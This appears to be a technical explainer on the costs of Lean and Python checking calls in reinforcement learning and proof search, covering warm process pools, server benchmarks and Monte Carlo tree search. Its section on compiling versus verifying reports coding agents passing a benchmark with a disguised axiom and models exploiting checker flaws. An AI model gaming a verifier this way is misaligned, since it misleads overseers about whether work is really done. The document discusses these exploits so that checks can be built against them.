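# The cost of proof-assistant and code-execution calls in tree search and reinforcement learning

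## What a checking call does and where its time goes

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, where every step has to follow from fixed rules. Lean and Isabelle are two of the best known. Researchers now train language models to write proofs for these assistants, much as they train models to write code. In both cases, an outside program checks the model's output. The proof assistant checks proofs, while code usually goes to an interpreter, which runs it against some tests inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or hostile code can do little damage. A checking call is one request to such a program to check a piece of text and report the result.

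Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, while proof assistants run on ordinary processors. When proof checking falls behind, the expensive accelerators sit idle. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, timed a training run on eight GPUs in which each step took about 1,050 seconds, including about 420 seconds spent waiting for the proof assistant Lean.

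### A short proof in Lean

Here is a complete Lean file.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem square_is_nine (x : ℤ) (h : x = 3 ∨ x = -3) : x ^ 2 = 9 := by
  rcases h with hpos | hneg
  · norm_num [hpos]
  · norm_num [hneg]
```

The first line, the header, imports Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* reports that the library holds 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions. The statement after the header is that if an integer x is 3 or −3, then its square is 9. Everything after the word `by` is a list of tactics, which are commands that simplify the current goals or close them.

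The proof state between any two tactics consists of the open goals and the available assumptions. This proof starts with one goal, x² = 9, and one assumption, `h`. The tactic `rcases` splits `h` into its two cases and leaves two goals. Both goals are still x² = 9, but one comes with the assumption x = 3 and the other with x = −3. The arithmetic tactic `norm_num` closes each goal, and the proof is finished because no goals remain. Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale*, an engineering account from a company that trains theorem provers, draws a proof like this as a tree with proof states as nodes and tactics as edges.

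### Where the calls come from

The simplest way to use a model with Lean is whole-proof generation, in which the model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it in one call. The model receives no proof states while writing, so Lean can't detect an error on line 3 of a 40-line proof until the model has written all 40 lines.

In step-level search the model proposes single tactics. A search program runs each one, records the resulting proof state, and builds a tree of states until some branch has no goals left. This needs a process that stays alive between tactics, usually a REPL (read-eval-print loop), which accepts commands one at a time and keeps what it has loaded. According to the Lean REPL's documentation, a client submits a theorem with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof and receives the open goal and a number for its proof state. The client then sends a tactic with that number.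 Sending `rcases` in the example above would return a new number and the two remaining goals. Backtracking takes no extra work, because earlier numbers stay valid. The REPL also accepts whole commands, so it can be used for whole-proof generation.

The number of calls per theorem differs a lot between tactic-by-tactic search and whole-proof generation. For example, a hypothetical search that visits 100 proof states and tries eight tactics at each makes 800 calls for one theorem, most of them short. Whole-proof generation makes one call per attempt, but a serious effort at a hard theorem can take hundreds of attempts.

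Training multiplies the time spent on checking. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each complete attempt, called a rollout, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For theorem proving, the reward normally comes from the proof assistant, so every rollout needs at least one checking call. According to *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a cloud service for Lean, a typical training step samples thousands of candidate proofs, and the requests all arrive in a burst at the end of the sampling.

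A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Milikic and colleagues credit to the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. It scores several rollouts of the same task against each other. Each rollout's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If Lean accepts two of eight attempts at a theorem, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof scores about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Computing these scores requires all eight verdicts, and in the ordinary form of GRPO the model does not update until every group in the batch is complete. Milikic and colleagues used 128 problems with eight rollouts each, which makes 1,024 proofs to check before each update.

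A whole project can require tens of millions of checks. Kantorov (2025), in *Lean's I/O usage while using Mathlib*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, gives the example of 1.8 million statements with 32 attempts at each, or 57.6 million checks. These would occupy a single processor core for 667 days at one second each, or for more than nine years at five seconds each. Harmonic ran Lean on nearly 500,000 processors at once while its system worked on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

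### One Lean call from start to finish

A cold start occurs when the file above arrives at a machine where no Lean process is running. The operating system launches Lean, which initialises itself, reads the header, and looks for the compiled library files. These files have the same layout on disk as in memory, so the operating system can map them directly into the process and Lean has no decoding to do (Lean Language Reference, *Elaboration and Compilation*). This design makes imports faster. *Are We Fast Yet* (Ullrich, 2024), a talk by one of Lean's developers, put the time to import Mathlib at 10.6 seconds in the older Lean 3 and 1.5 seconds in Lean 4.

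Lean still has to access thousands of files. Kantorov traced a single import of Mathlib and counted about 88,000 file-status queries and 20,000 reads. The import took 42 seconds from a networked disk and 2 seconds from a local temporary directory. When 128 processes imported Mathlib from the networked disk at once, the time rose to 20 minutes. These are one user's figures on an older version of Lean, but anyone who plans to start a fresh process for every proof should probably check the disk first.

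Lean then builds its lookup tables. The general simplifier `simp` uses an index of all the lemmas that the library marks for it, and every new process rebuilds this index from entries scattered across the imported modules. Gerbscheid (2026), in *Performance cost of environment extensions*, timed the final stage of this assembly for each table. The `simp` index took 491 milliseconds, the table of type-class instances 132 and the parser's table 104. The tables that took 3 milliseconds or more add up to about 1.2 seconds. Memory mapping does not shorten this step. An older profile, which Ullrich posted in reply to Bentkamp (2023), *import bottleneck*, is consistent with this. A file containing only the import line took 1.72 seconds, of which parsing and elaboration together took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

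The fixed overhead also includes memory, which limits how many Lean processes fit on one machine. Mathlib adopted a new module system in November 2025. In a discussion opened by Morrison (2025), *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, Ullrich reported that the memory needed to open the library had fallen by 2.8 gigabytes, or 48%. Files that do not opt in, including the example above, still need as much memory as before.

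The loading time described so far depends only on the header. Attempts at two unrelated theorems have the same loading time if both begin with `import Mathlib`, and a warm process, one that already has the library loaded, avoids it entirely. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the median check took 5.14 seconds with a fresh process and about one second with the library already in memory. To avoid repeated loading, *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) splits each incoming script into its header and body and sends the body to a process that has already loaded that header.

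Once the library is loaded, Lean processes the rest of the file one command at a time. A command is a top-level item such as a definition or a theorem. Lean parses each command, elaborates it, passes the result to the kernel, and adds it to the environment, which stores everything defined so far.

Elaboration, the stage in which Lean runs the tactics and turns the source text into a full formal proof term, takes most of the variable time. In Ullrich's 2024 breakdown of the time to build Mathlib, type-class inference took 45%, the simplifier 11%, other tactics 16%, the kernel 4%, and parsing 0.2%. Type-class inference is Lean's automatic search for background facts that a lemma needs before it applies, such as the fact that the integers form a ring. Proof source rarely includes these facts, so a short line can trigger a long search. Mathlib consists of polished proofs by people, so the proportions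 may well differ for a model's attempts.

A tactic that fails can take longer to run than one that succeeds, and a model in training produces a great many failing tactics. Lean's search for a type-class instance, for example, fails only after exploring the entire search space (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, *Growing Mathlib*, 2025), and that space grows with the library. Search also makes a proof's length a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A fifty-line proof made of small explicit steps may check faster than one call to a powerful tactic.

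The kernel is the small trusted program that checks the finished proof term. Even a complicated or buggy tactic can't compromise the logic because, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, it must still produce a proof in the kernel's own language. The kernel receives a complete term and tests whether it obeys the rules of Lean's type theory, which is usually much less work than finding the term. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a benchmark of rival checkers, the official kernel took 33.7 minutes to re-check all of Mathlib, and the fastest independent checker took 63 seconds. Ullrich (2026), in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*, reports a full build in 9 minutes 30 seconds with about 23 processor cores busy, or roughly 218 core-minutes. If the official kernel ran on a single core, its share of the build's processor time is about 15%. This figure is rough because the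 machines and library versions differ, but like the 4% from 2024, it suggests that checking is a small part of the total. When a proof leaves a long calculation for the kernel to evaluate, however, the kernel takes most of the time.

Finally, Lean replies with a list of errors and warnings, their positions in the text, and any goals that the proof left open. Producing this reply takes little time unless the client requests a full record of every proof state. A reply without errors means that the file compiled, but a file can compile without proving the intended theorem. Xin and colleagues list the ways this can happen: the file may contain `sorry`, add a convenient axiom, or restate the theorem as something easier. A training system has to test for these as well, or the model will learn to produce them.

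### The same call for Python

A call that runs model-written Python follows the same outline. An outer program creates the sandbox, which may be anything from a restricted process to a small virtual machine, and starts the interpreter inside it. The interpreter imports the libraries the code uses and runs the code on each test input under time and memory limits. The outer program then compares the outputs with the expected ones, reports the result, and removes the sandbox. Creating the sandbox, starting the interpreter and importing the libraries take about the same time for every attempt with the same set-up. The running time depends on the attempt and the number of tests, and it would have no upper bound without a time limit, because a model can easily write a loop that never ends.

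Proof-assistant and code-execution calls overlap because Lean is also a programming language. According to the Language Reference, commands can run arbitrary input and output operations while Lean elaborates them. Xin and colleagues therefore run each Lean request in its own sandboxed process, which cannot access the network or write to the file system.

### Latency, throughput and the time for a batch

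The speed of checking calls can mean latency, the time one call takes, or throughput, the number of calls that finish per second. A step-level search is sensitive to latency because it needs the results of earlier tactics to choose which state to expand next. For a training run that checks a thousand finished proofs, throughput matters more than latency.

Xin and colleagues separated the two by running the same 5,000 proofs on an eight-core machine with different numbers of simultaneous requests.

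| Requests in progress | Median latency | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 s | 0.29 per second |
| 4 | 0.98 s | 1.11 per second |
| 8 | 1.05 s | 2.09 per second |
| 16 | 4.68 s | 2.09 per second |

Up to eight simultaneous requests, throughput rises almost in proportion and latency hardly changes. Beyond eight, the requests compete for the same cores, so each takes more than four times as long and throughput stops rising. This fits the usual setup of one worker per core, where a worker is a process that handles one checking call at a time. Dos Santos and colleagues found that a Lean REPL never used more than one core. Newer versions of Lean can process separate proofs in parallel, according to Ullrich's 2026 talk, but this helps little when a file contains a single theorem.

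In the top row of the table, where requests run one at a time, a rate of 0.29 proofs per second means an average of about 3.4 seconds per proof, more than three times the median. The faster half of the proofs therefore took at most 14% of the total time, and a minority of slow proofs took nearly all the rest.

Slow proofs matter even more when a training step has to wait for the whole batch. Let *W* be the total work, meaning the sum of all the individual checking times, let *m* be the number of workers, and let *L* be the time of the slowest single check. In *T* seconds *m* workers can do at most *mT* seconds of work, so *T* must be at least *W/m*. One worker handles each check from beginning to end, so *T* must also be at least *L*. Hence

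*T* ≥ max(*W/m*, *L*).

If every idle worker immediately takes the next proof in the queue, the batch takes at most twice this lower bound. All the workers are busy until the last proof starts, so it starts no later than *W/m*, and the batch ends within *W/m* + *L*.

To illustrate the bound with invented numbers, suppose 64 workers check 1,024 proofs, 16 each. The batch takes 80 seconds with cold starts at 5 seconds per proof, and 16 seconds with warm processes at 1 second per proof. If one proof instead takes 60 seconds, *W/m* rises to about 81 seconds in the cold case and is still the larger term, so the slow proof hardly matters. In the warm case *W/m* is only about 17 seconds, but the batch takes at least 60. Warm processes therefore make the typical check five times faster but shorten the batch by only about a quarter at best. If the slow proof is last in the queue, the warm batch takes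 75 seconds, because that proof starts after 15. Doubling the number of workers would not lower the 60-second minimum, and most of the workers are already idle for most of that minute.

Milikic and colleagues timed a run with these same batch and pool sizes and a limit of 60 seconds per proof, and checking took about 420 seconds. In a separate test, they found that going from 64 workers to 96 raised throughput by less than 1%, and they inferred that the slowest checks set the batch time. That may be true of the test, but it can't fully explain the 420 seconds, because no single check could run longer than 60. If all the workers were busy throughout, each proof took about 26 seconds on average, which suggests a heavy total load. Competition for processors could also explain why the extra workers helped so little. The machines they describe have 64 or 72 cores, which 96 workers would have had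 to share, much like the 16 requests on eight cores in the table above.

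## Checking whole proofs in bulk with warm Lean processes

When a training run uses whole-proof generation, each attempt is a complete file that Lean can check in one call, and no later call depends on the outcome. The checker can therefore be a simple pool of warm Lean processes, one per core, with each new proof going to whichever process is free.

Whole-proof checking doesn't need to keep state between calls, so if a worker crashes, the client can send the same text to another one. If checking falls behind, the operator can add machines without changing the training code. Recovering from crashes and adding capacity are harder in step-level search because its proof states exist only inside particular processes.

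*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes InfiniLean, a large service of this kind. Clients send Lean source text instead of a file path, so any copy of the service with the right versions of Lean and Mathlib can answer any request. Cluster software adds and removes copies as demand changes. The service supports a proving system in which language-model agents delegate parts of a proof to further agents. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents, too many for the Lean processes on one machine to serve.

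Loading the library once and reusing it is standard practice. In the discussion that Kantorov started, Ullrich called it "common wisdom" to do all of a machine's training in one process that loads the imports once. Once the library is in memory, the workers need almost no coordination, so a large project can run a great many of them. According to Milikic and colleagues, the team behind the theorem-proving model Kimina-Prover used 640 processor cores for checking during reinforcement learning.

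### How Kimina Lean Server handles a request

Dos Santos and colleagues released Kimina Lean Server as open-source software in April 2025, after using it to train Kimina-Prover. It is a web server in front of a pool of Lean REPLs, each in its own operating-system process. A client sends a list of scripts, and the server handles each script as follows:

1. It separates the header from the rest of the script, the body.
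2. It looks in the pool for an idle REPL that has already processed the same header.
3. If it finds one, it sends only the body. Lean elaborates the body on top of the library that is already in memory.
4. If it finds none, it starts a new REPL and processes the header first. When the pool is full, it makes room by closing the REPL that has gone unused for longest. Programmers call this rule least recently used, or LRU.
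5. It returns Lean's messages and the elapsed time. On request it adds a record of every tactic with the goals before and after it.

In the first section's example proof, the header is `import Mathlib` and the body is the theorem `square_is_nine`. The same REPL can check any later script with that header. Each script starts from the environment that the REPL saved just after the import, where `square_is_nine` is not defined. Eight attempts at one theorem can therefore all use the same name without a clash.

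Since the header is the lookup key, the method works best when all scripts share the same header. A batch with dozens of different headers would make the server repeatedly close and restart processes. Xin and colleagues avoided this in their tests by replacing every proof's imports with a single `import Mathlib`.

### What the server's own benchmark measured

Dos Santos and colleagues timed the server on 9,419 valid proofs from the NuminaMath-LEAN dataset, using Lean 4.15 on a Google Cloud machine with 72 cores and 540 gigabytes of memory. They also ran two existing tools on the same proofs. LeanInteract manages several REPLs from Python, and leanclient controls Lean through the language server that code editors use. The times below are in minutes and seconds.

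| Cores | Kimina | LeanInteract | leanclient | Worker-seconds per proof, Kimina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42:40 | 87:35 | 109:55 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 21:48 | 45:51 | 56:58 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 11:33 | 24:11 | 30:16 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 7:56 | 12:56 | 18:01 | 3.2 |

The last column needs some explanation. Dos Santos and colleagues report an average verification time of 0.051 seconds at 64 cores. This is the total elapsed time divided by the number of proofs, not the time Lean takes to check one proof. Sixty-four workers ran in parallel, so the average proof used 0.051 × 64, or about 3.3, seconds of worker time, including any idle time. Worker-seconds are more useful for planning because you can use them to calculate how many cores a given load needs.

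Scaling weakens beyond 32 cores. Going from 8 cores to 32 made the run 3.7 times faster, but doubling from 32 to 64 made it only 1.5 times faster. Idle workers at the end of the run or competition for memory could cause this. Milikic and colleagues found an even smaller gain on their own system, where going from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by only 15%.

To isolate the effect of reuse, Dos Santos and colleagues repeated the 64-core run with a fresh REPL for every proof. It took 15:28 instead of 7:56, or 6.3 worker-seconds per proof instead of 3.2, so reuse roughly halved the time.

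Kimina's lead over LeanInteract seems to come almost entirely from this reuse. Dos Santos and colleagues started a new LeanInteract server instance for each proof, so the table compares warm processes with cold ones. They explain that a pool of reusable instances would have required the same engineering as their own server, which is a fair point about convenience. LeanInteract's 12:56 at 64 cores is faster than Kimina's 15:28 without reuse.

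The gap may also have narrowed since then. In *REPL*, Poiroux (2025), who wrote LeanInteract, announced an experimental version of the REPL that automatically finds reusable work. His first test file took about 8 seconds, and a second file with the same import took about 0.02 seconds.

The times for leanclient mostly reflect the speed of Lean's language server. In a profile on leanclient's *Benchmarks* page, which its maintainer marks as outdated, the tool spends 94% of its time waiting for that server. The server also does editor-related work that a training run doesn't need.

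### Why a sevenfold gain in latency becomes a twofold gain in throughput

Xin and colleagues, who built the competing service AXLE, ran a second comparison on an eight-core machine. They used 5,000 proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, about 94% of which were valid. Each system handled eight requests at a time with a limit of 150 seconds per proof.

| System | Median latency | 90th percentile | Throughput | Worker-seconds per proof |
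|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 per second | 3.8 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 per second | 3.8 |
| Fresh Lean process | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 per second | 7.8 |

Starting a fresh process for each proof makes the median proof take almost seven times as long as with Kimina, but only halves throughput. A cold start adds roughly 4 seconds to every proof, which is a large increase for a proof that needs 0.75 seconds of elaboration. Throughput depends on the mean time, however, which a minority of slow proofs raise to 3.8 seconds, so the extra 4 seconds only double it. Five of the 5,000 proofs reached the time limit. If each occupied a worker for the full 150 seconds, that 0.1% of the proofs used 4% of all worker time.

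The same reasoning gives a general rule. If loading the library takes *c* seconds and the rest of the check takes *e* seconds on average, a cold process spends *c* + *e* on each proof and a warm one spends *e*. Warm processes therefore multiply throughput by

(*c* + *e*) / *e* = 1 + *c*/*e*.

The gain is large for short checks and small for long ones. The table below applies the rule to four workloads. The rows for the two workloads that Milikic and colleagues measured are estimates, because they use the 4-second loading time from the test above.

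| Workload | Loading time *c* | Rest of the check *e* | Gain from warm processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive queries to InfiniLean | 20 s or more | 0.2 s | 100-fold or more |
| The 5,000 proofs of Xin and colleagues | 4 s | 3.8 s | 2.1-fold |
| GRPO training, Milikic and colleagues | 4 s | 26 s | 1.15-fold |
| Outputs of three public provers, Milikic and colleagues | 4 s | 77 s | 1.05-fold |

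The first row uses figures from Ganguly and colleagues, who report that imports take tens of seconds in their setup, while elaboration on a warm worker takes about 0.2 seconds. The last row uses data from the collection of a benchmark, during which a pool of 64 warm workers checked 78,074 attempts by three public theorem-proving models at 0.835 per second, or 77 worker-seconds each. Workers were probably idle for some of that time, so the true gains in the last two rows may be somewhat larger. Even so, warm processes speed up a training run full of hard or failing attempts much less than a benchmark of finished proofs. Both published server benchmarks used proofs that were nearly all valid.

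Milikic and colleagues also compared Kimina Lean Server with their own pipeline, another pool of warm processes, by checking 10,000 proofs from NuminaMath-LEAN on each with 64 workers. Kimina was slightly faster, taking 0.164 seconds per proof compared with 0.179. But across 64 workers, 0.164 seconds per proof is about 10.5 worker-seconds, more than three times the 3.2 that Dos Santos and colleagues measured with the same Lean version, the same number of workers and proofs from the same dataset.

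Several differences could explain this. The processors were of a different make, and Milikic and colleagues retried each proof that timed out once. Their client also used ten connections that each submitted up to eight proofs and waited for all of them, so one slow proof could leave several workers idle. The threefold difference between these two careful tests of the same software is larger than the difference between most of the rival tools. A team that wants to know how many cores it needs should probably time its own model's attempts on its own machines.

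Sending requests faster than the workers can finish them does not help, as AXLE's figures for 1 to 16 simultaneous requests in the first section show. However, the extra requests did not change the numbers of accepted, rejected and timed-out proofs.

### Shared processes or one process per request

A warm process may check thousands of unrelated proofs, and Xin and colleagues object that one proof could affect the next. A request can leave behind definitions, changed options, registered attributes or memory that the process never frees. The REPL offers some protection, because each body starts from the environment saved after the import. But a Lean file can run ordinary programs during elaboration, inside the same process as the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists some kernel bugs that only a malicious program in the same process could exploit, an arrangement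 the release notes describe as "already known to be unsafe".

In reinforcement learning, a leak of this kind could lead to a reward for a wrong proof or no reward for a correct one. Either error would be hard to notice, because checking the same proof again on its own would give the right verdict.

Crashes are less of a worry with Kimina's design because each REPL has its own process. A crash should end the request in progress and require one reload of the library, but the other REPLs in the pool can keep running.

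AXLE avoids the problem by running each request in a separate sandboxed process, so nothing carries over from one request to the next. Separate processes can still start warm, because an operating system can clone a process that has already loaded the library, and the clone shares its parent's memory until one of them changes something. In the comparison above, AXLE's median time was 0.3 seconds longer than Kimina's, which Xin and colleagues attribute to the isolation. Its throughput was only 2% lower, because 0.3 seconds is small next to the mean time of 3.8 seconds.

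In the same comparison, Kimina, AXLE and the fresh processes gave identical verdicts on all 5,000 proofs, so no leak in Kimina's shared processes changed a result. However, these were ordinary proofs, and nearly all were valid. The test is weak evidence of how often leaks would matter with a model that has received thousands of updates towards whatever the checker accepts. Isolation reduces throughput by only 2%, so it looks like a worthwhile precaution for a training run.

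AXLE keeps no proof states between requests, so it can't support step-level search, and Xin and colleagues recommend other tools for that. The public version also accepts only a fixed header for each Lean version, typically `import Mathlib`, and someone has to build and register any other project in advance.

### Compiling is not the same as verifying

All the timings so far are for compiling, and a file can compile without proving the intended theorem. Xin and colleagues describe two coding agents whose solutions on FormalQualBench, a benchmark by the company Math Inc., passed an ordinary build using a disguised axiom.

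AXLE's tool `verify_proof` addresses this by taking two files, the candidate proof and a separate statement of the theorem. It rejects the candidate if a declaration

- contains `sorry`,
- relies on any axiom other than the three standard ones in Lean's library,
- has a type that differs from the formal statement, or
- carries the label `unsafe`, which permits code that bypasses the kernel.

Checks at this level add little time. Xin and colleagues report only a small overhead compared with plain compilation, and the 10,000-proof test by Milikic and colleagues supports this finding. The Milikic pipeline also elaborates the original theorem, checks that the proof preserves its statement, and rejects forbidden constructs. It took 9% longer per proof than Kimina, which only compiled. The two systems differ in other ways too, so 9% is not an exact measure of the time these checks add, but it suggests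 that there is no good reason to skip them in training.

A program can still get past these checks by using Lean's programming features to add a declaration that did not go through the kernel in the normal way. `verify_proof` assumes that every declaration in the environment did. Stricter tools close this gap with a replay, which starts from a clean state and sends the declarations through the kernel again. The Lean Language Reference describes one such tool, lean4checker, as protection against metaprograms that deliberately bypass Lean's handling of the kernel's state. lean4checker still relies on the compiled files having the correct structure.

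SafeVerify and Comparator both replay a proof and compare its statement with the intended one. Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. According to the *Comparator* documentation, it needs a sandboxing program and a program that exports proofs from Lean, and it can pass the proof to nanoda, a second, independently written kernel.

These safeguards take a lot of time. Xin and colleagues ran all three checkers on 1,000 real requests to `verify_proof`, four at a time on a 16-core machine, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The mean times below are calculated from the throughput.

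| Checker | Median | Mean | Throughput | Agreement with `verify_proof` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 9 s | 0.43 per second | – |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 37 s | 0.107 per second | 992 of 999 (99.3%) |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 150 s | 0.026 per second | 938 of 938 (100%) |

Comparator is 99 times slower than `verify_proof` by the median and about 16 times slower by throughput. The throughput gap is smaller, again because a few long proofs dominate the mean. Part of the difference is loading time, since SafeVerify and Comparator reload the imports for every request and warm processes don't.

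The agreement rates look very high, and all seven disagreements with SafeVerify have a harmless cause. Lean gives private helper definitions internal names that include the file name, so SafeVerify reports a helper as missing when the same source appears under a different file name. Comparator and `verify_proof` both accepted those submissions. The 62 requests missing from Comparator's row timed out.

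However, most of this agreement is on proofs that every checker rejected. `verify_proof` and Comparator both rejected 880 candidates and both accepted 58. Only those 58 can show whether `verify_proof` accepts proofs that a stricter checker would reject. None of them was bad, but the true rate of bad proofs among accepted ones could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. The requests also came from users with no obvious reason to cheat. Xin and colleagues show that someone can write a file that passes `verify_proof` but fails a replay, though they have never seen one in ordinary traffic.

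One way to save compute is to run `verify_proof` on every proof and the stricter Comparator only on those that `verify_proof` accepts. For the 1,000 requests above, that would mean 58 Comparator calls. At 150 seconds each, they would take about 8,700 worker-seconds, slightly less than the 9,200 that `verify_proof` used for the whole set. The strict check would then roughly double the total worker time instead of multiplying it by 16.

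Proof-search systems already work this way. Ganguly and colleagues use warm workers during the search and Comparator only for the final proof. They also freeze the text up to the end of the theorem's statement so that agents cannot alter it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) similarly uses Kimina for intermediate checks, some of which may leave parts of the proof open, and requires a fresh verification of the finished work.

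Reinforcement learning is a harder case because every accepted rollout affects the model. Suppose 40% of a batch of 1,024 attempts pass the first check, about the share of valid proofs in the benchmark of Milikic and colleagues. Comparator would then have to check about 410 proofs, which would take 64 workers 16 minutes at the same average time per proof, while the entire training step in their experiment takes about 17.5 minutes. A training team might instead run Comparator on a random sample of accepted proofs and stop to investigate if any fail.

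Even the strict checkers depend on a kernel without bugs, and the Lean kernel needed several corrections in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes an emergency release in July to fix a bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, even when the user checked it with Comparator. The second kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that one proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

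Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found three more soundness bugs with the company's internal models. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), which lists the fixes, each bug requires deliberately constructed input and matters only for proofs from an untrusted source. A model in training is such a source, and these bugs show that models can find such flaws when directed to look for them. Teams that stay on an old version of Lean to match their training data, as Milikic and colleagues did with version 4.15 from January 2025, don't get such fixes.

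### Whether newer versions of Lean change the costs

Dos Santos and colleagues ran their benchmark on Lean 4.15, and Xin and colleagues ran theirs on Lean 4.27, which came out a year later. Starting a fresh process for each proof added about 3 worker-seconds per proof with Lean 4.15 and about 4 with Lean 4.27. The machines differed, so this isn't evidence that imports became slower, but there is no sign of a large improvement either.

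The module system, declared stable in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.27.0* (2026), mainly saves memory. It lets a library keep some of its data private, so files that use the library don't have to load that data. Ullrich reports that 64% of Mathlib's data is now private. For a pool of warm processes, the memory savings could matter more than speed. The two benchmark machines had 7.5 and 8 gigabytes per core, and a pool that needs half as much memory could run on cheaper machines.

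To use Lean's module system, a file must begin with the keyword `module`, which files in most existing datasets lack. A server could add the keyword automatically, but some proofs might then fail because the module system hides the bodies of definitions unless the library exposes them.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.0* (2026) reports that Mathlib's import time fell by about 10% because Lean now inserts entries faster into the kind of index that `simp` uses. That saves less than half a second on a 4-second cold start.

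The same release adds an experimental option that saves Lean's state just after the imports to a file, so that a later process can start from that snapshot instead of importing the library again. If the snapshot loads in a small fraction of a second, starting a fresh process for every proof would take little longer than reusing a warm one. This would isolate the proofs from one another and make much of the code for header lookup and LRU eviction unnecessary.

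Parallel elaboration of separate proofs helps bulk checking less than it helps people working in an editor. According to a Lean FRO presentation, it drastically lowers latency in files with many proofs. But in a busy pool every core already has a proof to check, so spreading one proof over several cores only takes core time from the others. At the end of a batch, when most workers are idle, a long attempt with several lemmas could use the free cores and finish sooner.

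Fixes to elaboration may matter most. Lean 4.34 removed an exponential slowdown in proofs where tactics repeatedly rewrite the assumptions, as `simp at h` does. One test case that had used more than 41 gigabytes of memory now finishes in about 1.2 seconds, and one Mathlib file needs 55% fewer processor instructions. A model in training can easily write such proofs. When one finishes in a second instead of running to its time limit, it saves far more worker time than any reduction in import time could.

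## Searching step by step over live proof states

Step-level search replaces one large call with many small ones. The benefit is that Lean rejects a bad tactic before the model writes the next one.

The model also receives the true proof state before each step. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) points out that a model writing a whole proof must both choose the tactics and work out for itself how each one changes the goals. NanoProof is an open-source prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems.

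A step-by-step search also runs the tactics that candidate proofs share at the start only once. Suppose eight ten-tactic proofs differ only in the last tactic. Checking them as whole files runs 80 tactics, while a search runs 17: the nine shared tactics and the eight alternatives for the tenth.

The biggest potential gain comes from working on open goals separately. One of Kripner and Straka's examples is the theorem that, for natural numbers n and m, n·m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. Splitting each number into the cases "zero" and "successor" leaves four goals. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability 0.3. A whole-proof attempt must close all four at once, which happens with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, so the model needs about 123 attempts on average. A search that keeps each goal it has closed needs an average of 1/0.3 attempts per goal, or about 13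 in total. For *k* goals with success probability *p*, the expected number of attempts is 1/*p*ᵏ for whole proofs and *k*/*p* for the search.

The formula exaggerates the gap, because real goals are less independent than this and a model that writes whole proofs can keep the parts that worked and repair the rest. But it explains why step-by-step search is most attractive for proofs that branch a lot.

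### The search loop

Most of these systems use a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. One pass through the loop, called a simulation, goes roughly as follows:

1. The search program starts at the theorem and follows the most promising tactics down the tree until it reaches a state that it has not yet expanded.
2. The model receives the text of that state and proposes several tactics.
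3. Lean runs each tactic on the stored state. The program discards the ones that fail.
4. The program stores the new states and adds them to the tree.
5. The model estimates how promising each new state is, and the program passes the estimates back up the tree, which changes the choices in the next simulation.

To choose among the tactics at a state, AlphaZero's rule picks the one with the highest value of

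*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the current estimate of the tactic's value, *P* is the probability the model gave it, *N* is the number of visits to the state, *n* is the number of times the program has followed this tactic, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for tactics that the program has rarely tried, so the program doesn't put all its search effort into one promising tactic. *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's paper on its prover of that name, describes a variant in which *P* is the share of the model's samples that proposed the tactic.

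Pantograph, an interface to Lean made for search programs, includes a simple loop of this kind. According to Pantograph's *Search*, the user supplies one function that chooses a tactic for a goal and another that sets each goal's priority. The example in the documentation uses a fixed list of tactics and no model. It proves that "p or q" implies "q or p" in 16 steps and 0.77 seconds, or 48 milliseconds per step. A proof with these tactics needs eight steps, so about half of the calls failed or led to dead ends.

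Trained models waste calls too. In a representative run of NanoProof, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that was already on the path from the root. The program discards these only after Lean has run them. The model also generates duplicate tactics, which left fewer different tactics than intended at 32% of the states. When Kripner and Straka forced more variety in the first token of each tactic, the success rate with 16 simulations rose by 2.0 percentage points on validation problems.

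### AND-OR trees

In the first section's example, the proof has to close both goals that `rcases` leaves. An AND-OR tree represents this with two kinds of node. Each goal is an OR node, because one successful tactic is enough to prove it. Each tactic's result is an AND node, because every goal the tactic leaves needs a proof. A tactic that leaves no goals succeeds immediately. The search ends when these rules mark the original theorem as proved.

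The program also needs a way to combine the estimates for several goals. According to *Nazrin* (2026), the 2022 system HyperTree Proof Search multiplies them. If the model estimates a 90% chance of proving one goal and a 30% chance of proving another, the tactic that produced them gets 27%. NanoProof instead uses the depth of the proof tree as a penalty. Only the longer branch counts, so if two goals need 3 and 8 more steps, the proof has depth 9, which is the 8 steps plus the tactic that created the goals. This rewards the model for splitting a problem into parts of similar size.

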